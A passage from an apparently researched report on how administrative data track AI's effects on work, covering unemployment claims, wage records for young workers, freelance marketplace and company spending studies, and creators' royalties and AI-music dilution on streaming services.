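The researchers also knew which employers to look at and when. The statewide count would hardly have changed. If a company lays off 1,000 Californians, all in highly exposed jobs, and 580 of them file claims in the same month, the three-month average rises by about 190 claims, or 0.4 percent, which is less than it changed in an uneventful October. For the average to rise by 5 percent, about 13,000 such workers would have to lose their jobs within three months.

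### Claims as a test of exposure scores

Economists have also used claims to check whether AI exposure scores predict job loss at all. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, collected monthly counts of benefit recipients by state and broad occupation group from 2010 to 2020. For each combination they calculated

$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{U}{U + E}$$

where $U$ is the number of people from the occupation group who receive benefits and $E$ is the number employed in it. If a state has 98,000 office workers in jobs and 2,000 former office workers on benefits, the risk is 2 percent.

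This measure captures job losses that headcounts miss, because an occupation can grow while many of its members lose their jobs, for instance if employers replace them with people who have different skills. In Nebraska, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs and the unemployment risk in those jobs mostly rose and fell together (correlation 0.86).

No single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well. The scores were also only weakly related, and on average one explained just 11 percent of the variation in another. A model that combined them did better, accounting for 18 percent of the variation in risk on top of what education, skills, season and region explained.

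The tracker uses two exposure scores separately. Its results barely change when its researchers use a stricter cutoff for high exposure or a newer version of the Claude data. Frank, Ahn and Moro's data end in 2020, and many of the scores they combined measure exposure to older technology such as computers and robots, so their result does not show that combining scores would improve a tracker of language models' effects.

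Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) extended the national claims data to October 2025 in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They found that unemployment risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. This gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. Risk in the most exposed occupations then leveled off instead of accelerating as AI spread. The narrowing also closely tracked the rise in interest rates.

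This weakens any warning that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. But the federal data have only 22 broad occupation groups, and a group that combines mathematicians, programmers and support technicians could hide losses in one of those occupations. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers say timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI there.

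### Why claims can stay flat while hiring dries up

People file unemployment claims after losing a job. The payroll decline among young workers came mainly from firms hiring less, and people who were never hired have no layoff to report to the state.

Some of these people would be new graduates with no earnings history, who cannot claim at all. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, which summarizes Dallas Fed research on such people in the CPS, young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs and poor job-finding rates among the unemployed were not the main reasons. This pattern would leave initial claims flat.

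Consistent with this, Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims from younger workers in exposed occupations. But the tracker's charts leave out claimants under 26, the age group in which payroll records show the clearest decline, because there are too few of them for a stable line. Figures for this group appear only in the accompanying spreadsheet.

Initial claims also don't measure how long people stay unemployed. If 50,000 people file each month and take three months to find work, about 150,000 are looking at any time. If hiring slows and the search takes four months, that number rises to 200,000 while initial claims stay at 50,000. A count of people who continue to receive benefits, like the one behind the unemployment risk measure, would reflect this increase, but it would leave out anyone still unemployed after their benefits run out.

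Other people are ineligible or do not apply. California's regular benefits exclude the self-employed, including gig workers, so the illustrator who loses half her commissions in July would not qualify even if she lost them all. Young employees may not have worked long enough to qualify, and some immigrants are ineligible because of their legal status. People who find another job quickly often don't apply, even if the new job pays much less.

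### Young workers in the wage reports

Employers' wage reports do record hiring, because a new employee appears on a firm's report for the first time. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used the QWI to study workers aged 22 to 24. The QWI doesn't record occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states by their exposure to AI. A receptionist at a software company therefore counts as working in an exposed industry, while a programmer at a construction firm may not.

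Hiring of young workers in the most exposed fifth of these industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Mainly because of this, their employment there fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustment, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appeared in most sectors, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites it as broadly consistent with its own payroll results.

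The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of young employees had shrunk. If a firm with 100 young employees hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40 percent. If it later has 88 and hires 35, the rate is still about 40 percent, although it hires five fewer people a year. An early warning based on the rate would have stopped while firms were still hiring fewer young people.

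The sudden drop is the paper's strongest evidence that AI was involved, but few businesses were using generative AI at the end of 2022, so it seems unlikely to have replaced many recruits within weeks. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or something else may have changed at about the same time. Tucker also found some signs that trends in these industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that interest rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment.

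Despite their long lag, the wage reports might have provided an earlier warning than the payroll study. If national hiring figures took about 15 months to appear in 2023, as they did in 2026, the drop in early 2023 would have become visible around the middle of 2024, more than a year before the payroll study came out. An analyst would have noticed it only by looking at young workers in exposed industries, and it would still have been unclear whether AI was the cause.

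Wage reports also include pay that the payroll study's research file omits. The reported wages of the salesperson who loses half her commissions to a chatbot would fall from $17,500 a quarter to $13,750. A researcher with access to the individual records could see this loss, though not the reason for it. The published QWI would include her wages only in an average for her industry, place and age group.

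Researchers can also use wage records to follow people from college into work. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually take. They then compared graduates' outcomes using Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau program that links college records to earnings. In the paper's September 2026 version, the employment rate of the most exposed new graduates was initially 5 percentage points lower, and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

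This lends some support to the idea that graduates who miss out on jobs exposed to AI end up in worse-paid ones, like the would-be analyst who becomes a home health aide. She can't file an unemployment claim because she wasn't laid off. Her lower pay would appear in her employer's wage report, but most researchers couldn't see it until a year or more later.

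## Freelance marketplaces and company spending on freelancers

Payroll files, unemployment claims and wage reports all leave out people who live on freelance work, because their clients pay them by invoice. But a good deal of freelance work now goes through online marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, which match clients with freelancers, handle the payment and keep a dated record of every job they arrange. The companies that buy the work also have records in the software they use to pay bills and manage company cards. Economists have searched both kinds of records for signs of displacement, and the marketplace data gave some of the earliest evidence that AI was taking paid work.

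### Why freelancers might lose work first

Suppose a software company buys eight blog posts a month from a freelance copywriter, at $150 each. In March its marketing manager finds that ChatGPT writes a passable draft, and in April he orders only two posts. The company owes the copywriter no notice or severance. Her income from this client drops from $1,200 a month to $300 without anyone deciding to dismiss her. A staff copywriter would probably also run the newsletter, sit in product meetings and help the sales team. AI could do part of her job, but the company would have to find someone to do the rest before it could eliminate her position.

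Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef expect early AI adoption to affect freelance work before it shows up in employment statistics, because employment contracts are rigid and bundle many tasks together (*Is generative AI a job killer?*, Brookings). Ramp, an expense management software company, adds in *AI's first substitution* that freelance tasks usually need little inside knowledge of the client. Research by Teutloff and colleagues, cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), offers some support. It found that in fields such as writing and translation, demand fell most for short-term jobs.

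However, clients can drop freelancers just as easily for reasons other than AI. If interest rates rise and the marketing budget shrinks, blog posts are also among the first things cut. Freelance records may show losses sooner than payroll records, but that speed does not help distinguish losses caused by AI from those caused by budget cuts.

### Posts, bids, contracts and payouts

When the software company first looked for a copywriter on a marketplace, it created a job *post* with a description, a category and a budget. Copywriters sent in *bids*. The company hired one of them, which created a *contract* with a start date and a price. After she delivered the work, the marketplace deducted its fee and sent her a *payout*. Only the contract and the payout are strictly administrative payment data. The post records an intention to buy. It is the earliest of the four signals and may come weeks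 before any payment, but it is also the least reliable because some posts never lead to a hire.

Replacing a freelancer with ChatGPT creates no record. Analysts can only notice that fewer job posts appear than expected, and they need a comparison group to estimate how many to expect. They may also miss cuts by existing clients. If a client with an open contract goes from ordering eight blog posts to two, the number of job posts does not change, and the cut appears only in the copywriter's payouts.

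The four records can also move in different directions. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a study by Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj that followed 312,143 freelancers on a large platform. Total contracts and earnings held steady after ChatGPT's release. But established freelancers sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids for nearly a year, while newcomers, many of them outside the United States, entered fields such as software development in large numbers. Some of the drop in bids may be ordinary turnover, because any group chosen for being active at one date will include people who later leave.

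Total payments on a freelance marketplace can stay steady while many freelancers lose much of their income. Suppose 100 freelancers earn $1,000 a month each, and 50 newcomers arrive and take 30 percent of the work. The marketplace still pays out $100,000 a month, but the original 100 now earn $700 on average. An early warning system would have to track individual freelancers' earnings to detect this loss.

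### The first months after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) draws on public Upwork profiles, collected in April 2023, that give about 80,000 freelancers' full job histories on the platform. It uses difference-in-differences to compare freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. The two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and its monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group.

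The average freelancer in the sample earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2 percent loss is about $10, too little for any household survey to detect. Most freelancers get no new job in a typical month, so the researchers put jobs and earnings through a log-like formula that can handle zeros. The results are not plain percentages, and the size of the earnings estimate depends on whether earnings are counted in dollars or cents. Other figures in the paper suggest a larger loss, with the number of jobs probably falling by more than 10 percent. The chance that a writer started any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, and writers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs.

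The strongest evidence that AI was responsible comes from designers, image editors and artists. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in April and July 2022, months before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues repeated the comparison for these freelancers and found that jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent. An unrelated slump in writing would not explain why artists lost work at a different time, after image generators were released. The most experienced and highest-rated freelancers lost at least as much as the others.

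Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts on a large global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. The 21 percent is compatible with Hui and colleagues' 2 percent because it measures what clients asked for across a whole category, including coding, while the 2 percent measures the transformed job counts of individual freelancers. Anyone setting a warning threshold would still have to choose between the two figures.

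Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining posts in the affected fields were more complex and offered higher pay. Average pay can therefore rise while work disappears. For example, if a category has 100 simple posts at $100 and 50 difficult ones at $400, the average is $200. If half the simple posts disappear, the average rises to $250, but the total pay offered falls by 17 percent.

### Larger losses by 2026, and some gains

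The losses have continued. A review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs*, estimated that online demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-specific work grew. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022, covering 2.26 million contracts from 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. They gave each freelancer the potential exposure score of the closest matching occupation, rather than comparing two groups. The score counted only tasks that a language model can speed up without extra software.

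After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7.0 percent relative to an unexposed category. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, so it was still widening more than three years after the release. This estimate also uses a logarithm adjusted to allow zeros, which gives a freelancer who loses her only contract about seven times as much weight as one who drops from ten contracts to nine. Trends before the release did not differ significantly by exposure, though the typical quarterly deviation was about 25 percent of the size of the main effect.

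Two features of the study's design probably make the loss look smaller than it was. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so the data leave out anyone who had closed an account by then, and freelancers who lost all their work seem most likely to have done so. The exposure scores also cover only language models. Graphic design scores 0 and illustration 0.05, which puts the illustrator in the comparison group even though Hui and colleagues found that image generators had reduced work for people like her.

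Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed categories, a strong profile (education, work history, good reviews) came to matter less for winning contracts, and price came to matter more. By the last four quarters, demand had shifted towards freelancers with lower hourly rates. If this is right, established freelancers may have lost more income than the count of contracts suggests. The evidence for this shift is tentative, because when the researchers shuffled the exposure scores at random among job categories, 12 percent of the shuffles produced a shift at least as large.

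Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared a sample of ChatGPT conversations with Upwork's job posts. They sorted both into the same 63 categories of work and checked which categories gained or lost share on Upwork between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 of them the pattern fits substitution, meaning the category was relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or was relatively rare in ChatGPT and gained share. Roughly half of the categories would fit by chance. Content writing is the clearest case. Its posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and its share of posts then fell from about 1.8 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.3 percent in the first half of 2026.

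The other 20 categories do not fit this pattern, since six were common in ChatGPT use but gained share, and 14 were rare but lost share. The baseline is also late. It is the first half of 2023, which came after ChatGPT's release and covers most of the eight months in which Demirci and colleagues found a sharp fall.

Some freelancers are gaining. Chin and colleagues classified a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these posts were about 52 percent higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be bigger but pay about the same per hour.

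The 1.5 percent difference in posted rates is much smaller than the figures Upwork publicizes. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported from Upwork's data that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40 percent more per hour than others, and that total earnings from AI jobs had grown by 25 percent in a year. In 2026 Allwork.Space reported, from another Upwork publication, that freelancers who use AI earned 34 percent more per hour. Upwork's figures are for earned rather than posted rates, but most of the gap probably comes from comparing programmers who build chatbots with people who do data entry.

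The gains also do not necessarily go to the people who lost work. A copywriter whose clients now use ChatGPT cannot easily start building chatbots. Teutloff and colleagues found that even in fields where AI complements freelancers, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices.

### What companies spend on freelancers

Marketplace records show what freelancers lose but not what their clients do instead. Ramp's customers pay suppliers through its company cards and bill payment service, so its records include payments to both freelance marketplaces and AI companies. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied sciences, used these records to look for companies that had switched from the marketplaces to AI.

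The study includes companies that spent steadily in 2021 and bought from a freelance marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022. It tracks their spending at seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these companies' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

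More than half of the companies that had bought from a freelance marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. Ordinary client turnover could explain a drop of this size. If a quarter of the remaining clients normally stopped using marketplaces each year, 58 percent would be gone after three years even without AI. The study has no earlier group, such as the clients of 2018, to show the normal rate.

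Marketplaces' share of company spending also began falling well before the dollar amount did. Quarterly growth in marketplace spending turned negative only by the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Until then, the share fell mostly because the companies' other spending was growing faster. A monitor designed to detect falling payments in Ramp's data would have raised an alarm about a year after the eight months in which posts dropped by 21 percent.

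### Three cents for a dollar

Stevens's best-known result is that the companies most exposed to AI spent only $0.03 more on AI for every $1.00 they cut from marketplaces. To get it, Stevens grouped the companies by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplace share of the most exposed group had fallen by 15 percentage points more than that of the least exposed group, and its AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. The ratio is

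$$\frac{0.8}{15} \approx 0.05$$

or five cents rather than three. The paper takes its three cents from repeated resampling of the data, which may account for the gap. It also describes the saving as 20 to 25 times, but three cents on the dollar implies 33 times and five cents about 19. In the next group down, the same method gives $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure lies somewhere between three and thirty cents, which is a wide range.

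The method also understates how much AI the companies bought, because it counts only the most exposed group's AI spending beyond that of the least exposed group. Suppose the least exposed companies raised their AI share by 2.5 points and the most exposed by 3.3. The method uses the 0.8-point difference. If the most exposed companies needed all 3.3 points to replace 15 points of freelance work, they spent 22 cents on AI for each dollar of freelance work replaced. Across all the companies, the AI share rose more than five times as much as the marketplace share fell, so most AI spending evidently pays for something other than replacing marketplace freelancers.

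Stevens leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because their AI sales are hard to separate from their other sales. A company that replaced its illustrators with an image generator from Adobe or Midjourney would appear to have spent nothing on the replacement. As Stevens acknowledges, the data also omit the cost of running AI systems and of the engineers who maintain them. They don't include the time the marketing manager spends correcting ChatGPT's drafts either. Including any of these would raise the three-cent figure.

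The estimate of lost freelance spending is also uncertain. The most exposed companies spent significantly more on marketplaces in the last quarter of 2021 than in the baseline quarters, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT, though the later fall was much larger and lasted. Another problem is how Stevens grouped the companies. A start-up that spent most of its money on freelancers in spring 2022 to have a website built would be placed in the most exposed group, and its marketplace share would fall sharply once the website was finished, with or without ChatGPT.

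It is unclear what kind of company the most exposed group contains. Stevens describes its members as spending at least 75 percent of their money on marketplaces, in a sample where marketplaces took less than 1 percent of all spending. If that is true, they are very unusual businesses, perhaps agencies that resell freelancers' work. If they are simply the top quarter of the ranking, the description is wrong. Either way, the three cents should not be applied to ordinary companies. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that companies which relied heavily on freelancers cut back the most and adopted AI faster.

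### Heavy AI spenders hired more staff

A company that stops buying freelance work may be cutting labor or may be hiring. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's spending records for 21,559 US firms to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from public online profiles. The paper counts a firm as an AI adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, including spending with vendors of coding tools, image generators and cloud computing.

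The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee averaged about $34 per employee a month. Their headcount grew by 10.2 percent over the two years after adoption, compared with similar firms that adopted later, and their entry-level headcount grew by 12.0 percent. The other adopters, which averaged under $3, had no significant change.

Growing firms may buy more AI. Adopters were already growing faster before they adopted, so the researchers compared them with later adopters rather than with firms that never adopted. Even so, the heavy spenders' total headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. A firm that has just raised money may also buy AI subscriptions in the same quarter it starts recruiting.

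The heavy spenders are also small, with 27 employees on average. Together, the 1,664 companies had about 44,000 employees, under 2 percent of the sample's total. Growth of 10 percent among them is compatible with the fall in young workers' employment in the payroll records, which cover many more people.

The two Ramp studies can both be right. A company might hire a junior marketer, give her a ChatGPT subscription and stop buying blog posts from a freelance copywriter. Its headcount and AI spending would both rise, and the copywriter would lose a client. Some of the freelance work that AI appears to replace may therefore be going to employees who use AI. The copywriter loses the same income either way, but total employment does not fall by as much when an employee takes over the work.

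### Faults peculiar to these records

Payouts depend on fees as well as on demand. If a marketplace raises its fee from 10 to 15 percent, a freelancer on a $1,000 contract receives $850 instead of $900. Her income falls by almost 6 percent although her client pays the same. A fee increase also gives both sides a reason to leave the marketplace. Once the copywriter and the software company know each other, they can switch to direct invoices, and the marketplace then records a lost client although nobody has lost any work. Hui and colleagues could not observe work outside Upwork, though they cite earlier research suggesting that hiring online and offline are not close substitutes. In Stevens's data, direct invoices would appear as ordinary bills, but the study counts only payments to the seven marketplaces, so it would also record the switch as a drop in spending on freelancers.

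A single company's business decisions can distort the whole series. Upwork (2026) told investors that since June it had sped up moving large clients from its old enterprise service to Lifted, a separate platform. Ramp identifies marketplaces by merchant name, so unless it treats Lifted as part of Upwork, each of those clients will seem to stop buying freelance work. In the same remarks, Upwork reported that clients spent $914 million through its platform in the third quarter of 2026, and said the platform was shifting toward larger clients and more complex work. Total spending could therefore hold steady while thousands of small jobs disappear.

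Marketplaces also depend on search engines to bring in clients. According to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Upwork's managers blamed pressure on active client numbers on both the automation of simple work and changes in Google Search. Either would reduce job posts. Comparing categories that are more and less exposed to AI removes the effect of search only if the same share of clients in each group comes through Google.

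Galdin and Silbert (2025) report in *Making Talk Cheap* that the largest group of freelancers on Freelancer.com lives in India, with the United States second, and that most treat the work as supplemental income. A fall in payouts is therefore a poor measure of American households' losses, and much of the damage falls outside US statistics. Researchers interviewed 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Sixteen said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 of those 16 used AI in their own work. A US tracker would need to separate payouts by country, which the marketplaces can do but outsiders cannot do from public job posts.

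Outside researchers depend on what the platforms choose to release. They can copy public profiles, as Hui and colleagues and Siddiq and Zhang did, but this misses closed accounts and usually the job posts and bids. Only the marketplace has the full records, and it has a business interest in what they show. Upwork produced *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* jointly with OpenAI, and both companies benefit if clients believe that AI and freelancers work well together. Upwork's Future Workforce Index 2026 combines platform data with a survey of 2,400 US workers, which makes it harder to tell which findings rest on payment records. The figures may still be right, but a company that publishes by choice can stop, or change its categories, just when an early warning would be most useful.

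### Did freelancers lose work before employees did?

The dates give some support to the idea that freelancers were hit first:

| Evidence | When the decline began or showed | When the study appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork jobs in writing (Hui and colleagues) | From the end of 2022 | October 2024 version |
| Job posts in writing and coding (Demirci and colleagues) | By mid-2023 | Online January 2025 |
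| Hiring of young workers in exposed industries, from wage reports (Tucker) | Early 2023 | 2026 |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs, from payroll records (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | October 2023 | August 2025 |
| Company spending on marketplaces (Stevens) | Third quarter of 2024 | January 2026 |

Freelance writers lost work about ten months before the number of young employees on payrolls began to fall year on year. Freelance work may have almost no lead over hiring, though, since wage reports show that employers cut hiring in exposed industries at almost the same time as clients cut freelance posts. Headcount takes longer to fall because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

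The table also compares different occupations. The freelance evidence is strongest for writing, translation and images, whereas the payroll study covers all exposed occupations, including software developers and customer service representatives. A proper test would plot monthly freelance contracts against the number of employees on payrolls in a single occupation, such as copywriting. The marketplaces and ADP have the data for this, and Siddiq and Zhang have already matched Upwork's categories to the federal occupations. None of these studies makes the comparison, so staff writers may have lost work just as early as freelancers, or they may have kept their jobs while freelancers lost work.

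Slow publication used up much of the lead. Job posts had fallen by 21 percent by the middle of 2023, but *Management Science* accepted Demirci and colleagues' paper in June 2024 and put it online only in January 2025. Siddiq and Zhang finished their paper about three months after their last data, and Stevens took about four. At that speed, a researcher with data to July 2023 could have reported the decline by the autumn, around the time payroll headcounts started to fall and almost two years before anyone published the payroll result.

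## Royalties and platform payouts to creators

A *royalty* is a payment for the use of a finished work, so it can continue for decades after the creator finishes it, whereas a freelance client pays for a job once. Suppose the illustrator who lost half her commissions also has a picture book in print and 400 drawings on a stock image site. Her clients can stop ordering pictures within a week, but the book and the drawings keep earning, and her next royalty statement may be no smaller than the last.

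Royalties may therefore be slow to show displacement. But AI output also competes with finished works, often on the same platform and for the same pool of money. The companies that pay royalties count every sale, download or play, so they could in principle detect that competition as it happens.

### From a use to a statement

A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, and a streaming service pays for both. The money for the recording goes to the record label or, for an independent performer, to the distributor that uploaded the track. Much of the money for the composition goes through *collecting societies*, which license their members' works in bulk, collect the fees and divide them. The *Global Collections Report 2025* from CISAC, the societies' international federation, covers 228 of them in 111 countries.

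Streaming services have typically paid rights holders from a *pro rata pool*, a fixed sum divided according to each holder's share of all plays. Book publishers pay authors a percentage of each sale. Authors who self-publish e-books on Amazon also receive a percentage of each sale, plus a share of a monthly fund when subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's lending service, read their books.

Stock image sites sell subscriptions to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, describe a large site that pays artists 33 percent of the net price. If a customer pays $30 a month and uses ten images, each image costs $3 and its artist receives about $1. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) puts artists' usual share at 15 to 40 percent.

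The wait between the use and the payment depends on the contract, but it is typically about this long:

| Work | Who pays the creator | Typical wait after the use |
|---|---|---|
| Stock image | Image site | 1 to 2 months |
| Streamed track by an independent performer | Distributor | 2 to 3 months |
| Self-published e-book | Sales platform | 2 to 3 months |
| Book from a publisher | Publisher, twice a year | 3 to 9 months |
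| Song on radio or television | Collecting society | 6 to 12 months, longer from abroad |

Half-yearly accounts also make it harder to tell when a loss began. Suppose the illustrator's publisher closes its accounts on 30 June and 31 December and pays three months later. If sales of her book halve on 1 April, the total for January to June falls by only 25 percent, and she finds out at the end of September. The first payment that reflects the full loss arrives at the end of March, a year after sales fell.

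### Fewer uses, lower prices and a diluted pool

The royalty on a book or a stock image is the number of uses multiplied by the price and the creator's percentage. If a magazine generates a picture instead of licensing an illustrator's drawing, the number of uses falls. If the image site cuts its subscription price to compete with image generators, the illustrator earns less from the same number of uses.

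The average price alone can give a false alarm of lost income, however. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied a marketplace for commissioned art after an advanced image model leaked. The average price fell, but orders and total revenue rose, mainly because customers placed more cheap personal orders.

In a pro rata pool, a creator can lose money even if her plays and the subscription price stay the same. Her payout is

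$$\text{payout} = P \times \frac{s}{S}$$

where $P$ is the pool, $s$ is the number of plays of her tracks and $S$ is the number of all plays that qualify for payment. If other people upload AI tracks and listeners play them, $S$ rises and her payout falls. This is *dilution*.

The best public figures come from the French streaming service Deezer, which runs software that detects AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning the count was manipulated, for example with automated accounts. Deezer excludes streams from royalty payments when it detects manipulation.

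Suppose a service has a pool of $1 million for the month and 100 million streams. AI tracks account for 3 million of them, the top of Deezer's range, and 85 percent of those are fraudulent. That leaves 97 million streams of human music and 450,000 genuine streams of AI music. A composer with 1 million streams would receive:

| Case | Streams that share the pool | Composer's payout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
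| No AI tracks | 97 million | $10,309 | |
| AI tracks, fraud filtered out | 97.45 million | $10,262 | 0.5% |
| AI tracks, no fraud filter | 100 million | $10,000 | 3.0% |

With Deezer's filter, the composer loses less than $50 a month. This assumes that 85 percent of AI streams are fraudulent, which is the maximum. If only half were, she would lose 1.5 percent.

The example assumes that people play AI tracks in addition to the music they already listen to. If AI tracks replace human tracks, human musicians as a group still lose about 0.5 percent, but the loss could fall on a few of them. If all 450,000 genuine AI streams replaced plays of background piano music, a genre with 5 million streams, its composers would lose 9 percent, which a figure for the whole service would not show.

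The number of AI tracks uploaded is a poor guide to lost income. In 2025, Deezer received over 30,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up about 0.5 percent of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. By January 2026, it received 60,000 a day, and their share of streams was 1 to 3 percent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Uploads have since grown by another half, but Deezer still puts their share of streams at 1 to 3 percent.

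Other services may have a larger share of AI listening than Deezer, which keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that the company would also delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, found that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one AI track in their playlists. This does not show how much AI music they play, because a single track was enough to be counted. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

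### Fraud filters and new payout rules

Fraud affects royalties more than genuine listening to AI music does, at least on Deezer. Music In Africa reports that 8 percent of Deezer's streams were fraudulent in 2025. At most about a third of those came from AI tracks. If a service that had been paying for that share of fraudulent streams began to filter them out, each legitimate stream would earn almost 9 percent more (1/0.92). That would more than hide the 0.5 percent loss in the example. If the filter later got worse, payouts would fall even if people's listening didn't change.

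AI probably makes streaming fraud easier. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) describes how Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of bot accounts to play them. With many songs, a fraudster can play each one a modest number of times, which looks less suspicious than playing one unknown song many times. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that platforms pay royalties from a finite pool, so each successful fraud leaves less for other musicians.

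Streaming services also change their payout rules. The click-fraud paper discusses Spotify's policy of sharing revenue only with tracks that pass an eligibility threshold, and *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) notes that Deezer has revised its system. A musician whose tracks all fall below a new threshold loses all her royalties from that service in a single month, which would look like sudden displacement by AI in payment data.

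### Old work hides the loss of new work

A creator's royalties in any year come mostly from earlier work if that work sells for long enough. Suppose a children's author earns $20,000 a year in royalties. Income from her existing books, her *catalogue*, shrinks by 30 percent a year as readers move on. To keep her total steady, she needs $6,000 a year from new books. Then AI-written books compete with hers, and the income from new books halves to $3,000:

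| Year | Catalogue | New books | Total | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $14,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 | |
| 1 | $14,000 | $3,000 | $17,000 | −15% |
| 2 | $11,900 | $3,000 | $14,900 | −25.5% |
| 3 | $10,430 | $3,000 | $13,430 | −33% |
| Eventually | $7,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | −50% |

A creator's new income falls by half at once, but her total income takes almost two years to fall by a quarter. The publisher's payment schedule adds several months to that delay.

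Commissions and advances should fall first. An *advance* is money that a publisher pays an author up front, often partly at signing, and recovers from later royalties. Publishers that expect lower sales can offer smaller advances, or none, a year or more before the book would have appeared.

Advances also make royalty payments harder to interpret. If an author received a $10,000 advance and earns $1 a copy, the publisher owes her nothing more until the book has sold 10,000 copies. If sales dropped from 4,000 copies in the first year to 2,000 in the second, she would receive no royalty payment in either year. The royalty statement still lists the sales, so a researcher should use the royalties credited to the author instead of the money transferred.

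This delay arises only if AI reduces demand for new work but not for the existing catalogue. Dilution of a streaming pool affects old and new songs in the same month. A customer's decision to generate images instead of searching a stock site likewise affects old and new images at the same time.

### Collecting societies report record income

In December 2024 CISAC published a forecast, prepared with the consultancy PMP Strategy, of what AI would cost creators. By Wendel's summary, it puts nearly 25 percent of their revenues at risk by 2028, which could amount to €4 billion. CISAC's own accounts have risen since:

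| Year | Collections | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €13.1 billion | 7.6% |
| 2024 | €13.97 billion | 6.6% |
| 2025 | About €15.5 billion | 11.3% |

The 2023 figures come from *Global creators’ royalties up 7.6% to new high of EUR13.1 billion*, a notice by the German music collecting society GEMA. The 2025 figures come from *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026).

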